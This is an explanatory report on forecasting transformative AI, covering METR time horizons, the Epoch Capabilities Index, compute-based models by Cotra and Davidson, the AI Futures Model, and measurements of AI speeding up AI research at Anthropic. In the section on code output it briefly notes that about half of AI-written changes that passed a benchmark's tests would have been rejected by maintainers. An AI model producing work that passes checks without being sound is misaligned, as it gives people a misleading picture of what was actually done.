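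Mythos Preview's measured time horizon at 80% success is 3.1 hours. A working month of 167 hours is about 54 times as long, so the horizon must double about 5.75 times to reach it. That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 40 months if it doubles every seven. An AI that completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time would therefore arrive in spring 2028 or autumn 2029.

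A 50% success rate gives a much earlier date. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, about two more doublings would bring it to a working month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues extended the seven-month doubling trend in 2025, and their central estimate for the same milestone was mid-2029.

Errors in the starting horizon matter less than they seem to. If the true 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is half the measured one, the forecast date is one doubling later, or four months on the faster trend. Even a tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. An error in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling, so it matters more the further away the target is.

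METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also excludes failed attempts from the human times, though about half of the attempts at the longer tasks in its original study failed. Counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could itself be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the measured times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

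### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are nearly all technical, so the trend might reflect only the skills that AI companies work hardest on. Epoch AI's index is broader. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes it as combining 37 benchmarks, or standard tests.

Many tests are hard to combine on one scale because new models get nearly full marks on the old tests and old models get almost nothing on the new ones. Epoch uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty together. Models of middling ability connect the two ends of the scale, since their scores on both an older and a newer test show how much harder the newer one is.

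A point on the index has no everyday meaning. The scale assigns the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130, but a model that scored 260 would not be twice as capable. In statistical models of this kind, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor anywhere on the scale, though the factor differs between tests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's method uses the same kind of model but ties ability to how long tasks take humans. METR's number is easier to understand, but Epoch can include tests that nobody has timed people on.

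The logarithm of the horizon has the same role in METR's formula as the score has in Epoch's index. If both measured the same ability, a steady rise in points would correspond to a constant doubling time, and a steeper rise to a shorter one. According to Todd, Epoch dates the start of a faster trend to early 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the new pace at roughly twice the old one and notes that METR's trend sped up at about the same time.

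This agreement is good evidence that the acceleration is not just a result of METR's choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because both measures rely on questions whose answers can be checked. An index's composition also affects how it rates the most capable models. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on Epoch's post-2024 trend, while Anthropic's internal version of the index showed about six months' progress in two months. Todd suspects that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's gives more weight to mathematics.

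### Running out of long tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. METR's method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, because it estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

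In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty at first, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate. But by the end of February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

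The times for the long tasks are also less trustworthy. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the others. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks across the whole set. Paying several professionals to spend a week or a month on one task is expensive, and many would fail. METR also estimated the lengths of the tasks added in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. Those tasks solve the shortage of hard tasks, but the working-week reading for GPT-6 Astra probably rests on less direct measurement than the one-hour readings of 2025.

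Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the start of this easier range, and some of the rapid growth in time horizons after 2023 came from models crossing it.

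Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the easy stretch in early 2025, with a time horizon of one hour, so the easy stretch cannot explain the growth that followed. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, which is roughly 3.6 doublings, or one every three to four months.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and software scores the answers. Most jobs involve other people, changing circumstances and results that are hard to judge. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness delays automation without stopping it, at least among tasks tidy enough to be scored automatically, which were the only kind METR could test.

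How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the job. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and METR's own programmers took to fix problems in METR's software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long because they did not know the code. AI systems performed as the contractors' times predicted. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes.

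Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He converted scores on Epoch's index into 80% time horizons and compared them with the same models' performance on work inside the two companies. The converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In a separate comparison using the estimated best model of 1 September, the benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours, while the corresponding internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

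Some of this gap probably comes from how the comparison was made. The benchmark horizons are converted from another index, and a similar conversion by Todd gave Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about six hours, roughly double what METR measured. If OpenAI rated tasks by how long its own experienced staff would need, the difference between employees and contractors could account for another factor of 5 to 18. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect AI could not exceed 80% success, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. The slow growth is harder to explain this way, because these distortions should affect June and October about equally. But four months is a short period, and the mix of work may have changed as staff gave the AI harder jobs.

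METR accepts much of the criticism. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. In its follow-up work, AI performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI cheaply through reinforcement learning when software can check the answer, so AI may continue to improve faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

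Jobs also differ from the benchmark in the reliability they require. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a quarter of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. At that ratio, a model that completes a task half the time must double its horizon twice to complete it 80% of the time. Many jobs need higher reliability than that, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar to each other.

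That similarity weakened in early 2026. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour, a twelfth of its 50% horizon. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* saw this as a sign that noise had inflated the recent 50% readings. At 80%, Opus 4.6 was on or slightly below the existing trend, so its 50% figure was the less reliable of the two.

### Whether growth will stay exponential

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. They argue that planning and correcting one's own mistakes are general skills, so an AI that has learned to work for several weeks should soon manage several months. A reader of Todd's article objected that people do not develop this way, since a junior programmer who can handle tasks of several weeks may still be unable to direct a project that lasts years. Kwa and colleagues point out that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time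 horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived.

METR uses an exponential curve because it fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date). METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which would imply a coming plateau, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons for the original choice, but the comparison predates most of the recent speed-up. The fall in doubling time from seven months to under four already makes growth over the whole period faster than exponential. It is unclear whether that fall was a single step or the start of a continuing change.

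Before Mythos Preview was released, Todd wrote that an 80% time horizon of about six hours would be a sign of acceleration. The model's measured horizon was about three hours, still roughly three times that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. At a four-month doubling time, an increase of that size would take about six months. Todd thought the most likely explanation for the model's strength was an unusually large training run or chance, and one model is not enough to establish whether progress has accelerated.

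*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings by the end of that year or in 2027. It argued that AI companies had recently begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and that this spending could multiply quickly only while it was a small share of the total. The November 2026 figure of about 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown yet, although the change of tasks makes it hard to compare with earlier figures.

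### The length that would count as transformative

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not give a date for transformative AI, because nobody knows what horizon it requires. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month on plausible but indirect grounds. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that a horizon of about six months would let AI companies double the speed of their own research. Others might reasonably choose a year, or the ten years a scientist can spend on one problem. The dates below are all extrapolated from a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success in May 2026.

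| Target | Doublings needed | Four-month doubling time | Seven-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| Six months | 8.3 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| One year | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Ten years | 12.7 | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2033 |

Because growth is exponential, choosing a much longer target task delays the forecast date relatively little. A ten-year task is 120 times as long as a one-month task, but on the faster trend AI reaches it only 28 months later. A forecaster who believes that trend will continue would find a date in the 2040s hard to justify, unless the measured skills are not the ones that matter for transformative AI.

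The more serious doubt is that a long time horizon on self-contained tasks may be a poor guide to performance on long human projects. These usually involve many people, and much of the time goes on learning things that nobody wrote down. METR also excludes jobs that people could divide up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an AI could do a great deal of useful work without a long time horizon.

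Horizons also differ between fields. METR found that horizons were growing exponentially in several areas outside software, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A kind of work whose horizon is a thousandth of software's is about ten doublings behind. It would take more than three years to reach software's current level if its horizon doubled every four months, and nearly six years if it doubled every seven.

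## Models based on computing power and research effort

Extending a trend such as METR's gives a date without explaining why AI improves. If progress depends mostly on larger training runs, it will slow when chips or money run short, but it may speed up if AI does a growing share of the research. Some forecasters therefore model these causes by estimating how much computation a milestone requires, projecting growth in computing power and progress in algorithms, and finding the year when the available computation meets the requirement.

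### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, produced the most influential early model of this kind in 2020. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, so she used anchors from biology. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person needs about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to grow up and master a profession, then human learning takes around 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all nervous systems over the course of evolution performed around 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to figures in between, based on estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size with the methods of 2020.

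Cotra then projected how fast the price of computation would fall, how much the budget of the largest training run would grow, and how far better algorithms would reduce the computation required. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, the year by which she estimated an even chance that the largest affordable run would be large enough.

The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast date depends heavily on how they are weighted. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological estimates can move the date by decades, and that Cotra assumed the link between brain-sized computation and general intelligence without demonstrating it. According to estimates presented by Our World in Data, the largest training run on record is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The human-learning anchor has already failed, because GPT-6 Astra used nearly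 a thousand times that amount of computation and has not transformed society. The evolution anchor is still about a hundred trillion times larger than any training run, so it has not yet been tested.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate to about 2040, and in 2026 she wrote that she had underestimated AI capabilities again. The error came more from her inputs than from her method. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given ability every two to three years, but recent estimates put the halving time at under five months. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this type give central estimates around 2030 when they use updated trends.

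### Davidson's two models

In 2021 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked what a forecaster should believe who knew almost nothing about AI except how long people had been trying to build it. He adapted a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for events that have never happened. Suppose the chance of success in the first year of research was 1 in N. After n years of failure, the chance in the following year is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next k years is

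k / (N + n + k − 1)

Davidson counted from 1956, when AI research became a field, and his preferred value of N was about 300. By the end of 2020, 65 years had passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/380, or about 4%. The chance would be 9% with N at 100 and 1.5% with N at 1,000. He also counted attempts by researchers' working years and by growth in computation, both of which had risen steeply and so implied more attempts in the near future. Weighing these versions together, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

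Davidson offered these figures as a starting point for people to revise using evidence about AI itself. They are low because the method ignores that evidence. For example, a forecast based on calendar years would have been the same in 2020 whether the best AI system could write working programs or barely complete a sentence.

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is far more detailed. Cotra had projected progress in hardware and algorithms as trends that AI did not affect. Davidson kept her method of estimating the computation AGI would require, but let AI contribute to the research. According to AI Futures Project, he divided work on software and hardware into many tasks and estimated the increase in effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. As AI takes over tasks, total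 research effort grows, which increases effective compute and allows AI to take over more tasks. Davidson also assumed that ideas get harder to find, so the same effort brings ever smaller gains.

With Davidson's own settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. When forecasters enter the faster growth seen since he built it, the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model with a similar design, gives 2034. Sarma and colleagues note that the output depends largely on guesses about how quickly AI can take over research tasks, and that nobody has systematically replicated either Cotra's model or Davidson's. Davidson has since moved from estimating when AGI will arrive to studying how far AI could improve itself without more chips.

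### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). The supply of chips is growing more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips.

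Training runs cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely if the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, because the largest run's share of the total would have to double each year. A leading company can outgrow the market for a time by outspending its rivals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth in spending must eventually slow to what the company's revenue and investors can support.

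Algorithms are harder to measure than chips because their effect appears only in the finished model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put about 200 models on one scale of ability, using the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They compared the scores with the computation used to train each model to separate the gains due to larger training runs from those due to better software. They found that each year, a developer needed about one-sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same ability.

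Together, the two rates increase effective compute about thirtyfold a year, and algorithms account for slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. At that pace, a tenfold error in the estimated requirement moves a forecast by eight months, whereas it would have moved Cotra's by years at the rates she assumed.

Kaplan (2026), the head of science at Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. A reader of the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models could be exceptions. If outsiders have overestimated the computation used in recent training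 runs, they have also credited it with gains that came from algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

The sixfold figure does not apply at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but makes runs that are 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that discovered the technique and then enlarged its training runs to that size would measure a fourfold gain, although part of it came from the extra computation. Forecasts that assume computing power and research effort both keep growing can use the larger number. If computing power stopped growing, the same research would produce smaller gains.

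An experiment on very small models found much slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public recipe for building a language model and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on different combinations. With 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better recipes 3.7 times. Together they made it about 44 times as efficient, which is less than a doubling each year. The experiment left out companies' secret methods and the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, so it probably understates progress at the frontier.

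### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company from the present onwards. Its main inputs are the size of the company's human workforce and its computing power, which the company uses to train new models, run experiments and operate AI programmers.

The model combines human and AI programmers into one quantity, coding labour. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run. If the supply of chips stays fixed, extra programmers help less and less, because their experiments have to wait for a free machine. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth. In the forecasters' median estimates, the best researcher at such a company gets about four times as much from an experiment as the typical one.

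Experiments and taste together make up research effort, which improves the company's software, with diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find. Software efficiency multiplied by training computation gives effective compute, which determines how good the next AI is at coding and research taste. The cycle then repeats with that AI.

The AI Futures Project had little direct evidence on how fast AI acquires research taste, so it looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability in other skills. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on taste problems that have checkable answers. Eli Lifland slightly raised his estimate of AI's progress in taste because of the group's work.

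Each forecaster gives a range for every uncertain number. The software runs the simulation many times, drawing new values from these ranges each time, and counts how often each milestone arrives by each date. One crucial number is the effective compute needed for AI to become an Automated Coder. Cotra and Davidson based their compute requirements on the brain, whereas the AI Futures Project extrapolates from what AI can already do. Since August 2026 its forecasters have done this in three ways and combined the results.

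The original method extends METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon that a forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability. In April 2026, according to AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Lifland's requirement in the original model was about 125 years. Going from one year to 125 takes about seven doublings, or 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

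The forecast can also be based on revenue. The model relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its AI's ability, and the forecaster guesses how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but this relation may not last, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect slower growth, with median estimates of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

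They give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An Automated Coder is defined by how much coding AI gets done, so a forecaster can estimate the uplift it implies with less guesswork than the horizon or the revenue. However, present uplift is hard to measure.

### A worked example with coding uplift

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part that AI contributes is the uplift minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this part grows exponentially. If u₀ is today's uplift, d the doubling time and U the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, the wait is

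t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The part of the uplift due to AI must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, they take 15 months and the Automated Coder arrives in November 2027.

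| Present uplift | Doubling time | Threshold | Doublings | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The threshold of 32 comes from the full model with median settings. The present uplift of 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey in April 2026. The uplift of 1.04 is the low end of the range measured in a METR study, 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this range too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Switching between the two estimates of present uplift moves the date by two and a half years, far more than the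 choice of threshold does.

The doubling time also rests largely on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part due to AI grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Some of that jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Staff at an AI company probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would make the trend look too fast only if the exaggeration grew between surveys.

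The full model replaces the simple exponential with an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. Uplift grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as the last tasks that need a human disappear.

### The forecasts up to August 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4.5 and 4 respectively. The August update changed the method considerably but brought their dates forward only slightly. A larger revision followed in November.

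Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three methods use the same projections of computing power and research effort, and the same person chose the uncertain numbers in each. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his values, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

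### Objections and replies

The model depends on judgement more than its apparent precision suggests. AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasts also depend heavily on the model's structure. With Lifland's median settings, the predicted date for a coding milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder moved from January 2027 in the model behind *AI 2027* to December 2031 in the December 2025 model. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone, and another year from including computing power for experiments. New measurements of AI accounted for little more than half a year.

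The group defends the model by arguing that every forecaster relies on judgement, and that a model at least lets others see and change the guesses. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a bare opinion, but it does not make the date more accurate. A reader in AI Futures Project's discussion of the model complained that nobody could test it until an Automated Coder arrived or failed to arrive, but Kokotajlo had named some tests that could be done sooner. He wrote in December 2025 that he would take it as evidence for shorter timelines if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and for longer ones if it only doubled.

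The sharpest dispute has been over the shape of the time-horizon curve. AI Futures Project prefers a curve that rises faster than an exponential, because it expects AI eventually to outperform people on coding tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. Steady improvement in AI could produce such a curve. Suppose people start a task 20 points behind an AI but gain 10 points an hour, while the AI gains 8. They catch up after 10 hours, which is the AI's time horizon. If the AI gains 9 points an hour, the horizon is 20 hours; at 9.5 it is 40; and at 10 people never catch up, so the horizon is infinite.

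A physicist among the readers replied that a long but finite horizon is enough for an AI to be superhuman. A programmer does perhaps ten years of uninterrupted coding in a career, so a ten-year horizon would suffice. Chess engines became far better than any human without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. The physicist also doubted the straight lines in the picture, because extra time usually brings diminishing gains for both people and machines.

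The choice of curve matters a lot if growth is slow. In December 2025, replacing the faster-than-exponential curve with an ordinary exponential made Kokotajlo's date five years later, 2034. With a four-month doubling time, however, even the exponential gave 2030. The uplift method is less sensitive still to the choice of curve because its threshold is a modest finite number, and this was one reason the group adopted it.

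The model assumes that training data improve in proportion to algorithms and does not account for data separately. Lifland lengthened his December forecast partly because data might run short. Patel and Han's results make the omission look more serious, since most of the efficiency gains they measured came from data. But companies get better data partly by writing programs that filter and generate text, and AI systems that write code could speed up that work. A shortage would be most likely in fields where new examples can come only from slow experiments or scarce experts.

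The model assumes that growth in computing power will slow as companies run into limits on chip production, energy and investment. It leaves out the possibility that AI will help to design chips, build factories or enlarge the economy that pays for them. This omission may make the forecast dates for later milestones too late, but it hardly affects forecasts of an Automated Coder by 2030, because a chip factory takes years to build.

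More fundamentally, effective compute treats an AI's ability as a single quantity. Two models with the same effective compute may have very different abilities if one company uses more reinforcement learning or trains mainly on code. The AI Futures Project now calls the idea that one figure for training computation determines capability "increasingly fraught", and in August it began to show scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. The index makes ability easier to measure, but it is also a single number, so the problem remains. If AI's programming skill improves much faster than its judgement, a company could reach the Automated Coder milestone on schedule and still wait years for an AI that can run its research.

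## AI speeding up AI research

A research feedback loop exists when AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. This loop is central to the AI Futures Model, but until recently forecasters had to guess its strength. In 2026 economists worked out how strong it must be to sustain itself, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic looking for evidence of it.

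### When the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". If each discovery makes the next one much harder, a company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow down.

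The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is the speed at which research improves it, and C is the ability of the resulting AI. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The term ε(Ȧ, A) measures how past discoveries affect new ones without help from AI. The product measures the effect of the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up discovery.

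The sum has to exceed 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. Once efficiency has doubled, improvements must be twice as large to keep the growth rate constant. When the sum is above 1, each improvement raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.

Suppose efficiency first doubles in six months. If the sum is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. If the sum stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under four years, though some limit would stop this first. If the sum is 0.8, the next three doublings take 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the contribution from past discoveries alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms find the same, so any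 self-sustaining acceleration has to come from the loop through AI.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI already meets the condition. They rearranged it into three factors, whose product must exceed 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they put at 1 because both had roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which nobody has measured directly;
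- the number of index points that AI gains when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold, which they put at 6.5.

The unmeasured gain must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if upgrading from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

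Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 9%. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold falls to 7%. But research effort is probably more than tripling each year, which raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

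An acceleration can also begin and then die out. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in training, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that one, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Shortages of data, human judgement or chips for experiments could have a similar effect. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, said they did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

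### How much AI helps programmers and researchers

The best way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without it. METR did this between February and June 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second trial with newer tools did not produce a reliable result. METR lost developers who refused to work without AI, and its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not tell how long each task had taken them.

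People who estimate their own uplift give higher figures. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The two can differ because people use AI for extra work that they would not otherwise think worth doing. Looking back, respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR's trial found a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The trial involved different people and tasks, so it does not refute the survey, but it is a reason to trust the trend in the answers more than their level.

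Code output is a more objective measure but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer merged eight times as much code a day as before AI, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI-written code can pass its tests and still be poor. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in one standard benchmark. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though other METR staff disagree.

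Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure from the spring met with more resistance. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that, for the figure to be right, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did four hours' worth of thinking, meetings, writing and coding in every hour. Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

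### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the pace of progress itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study yet of how AI affects research at a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's records of their scores.

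Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may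 have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

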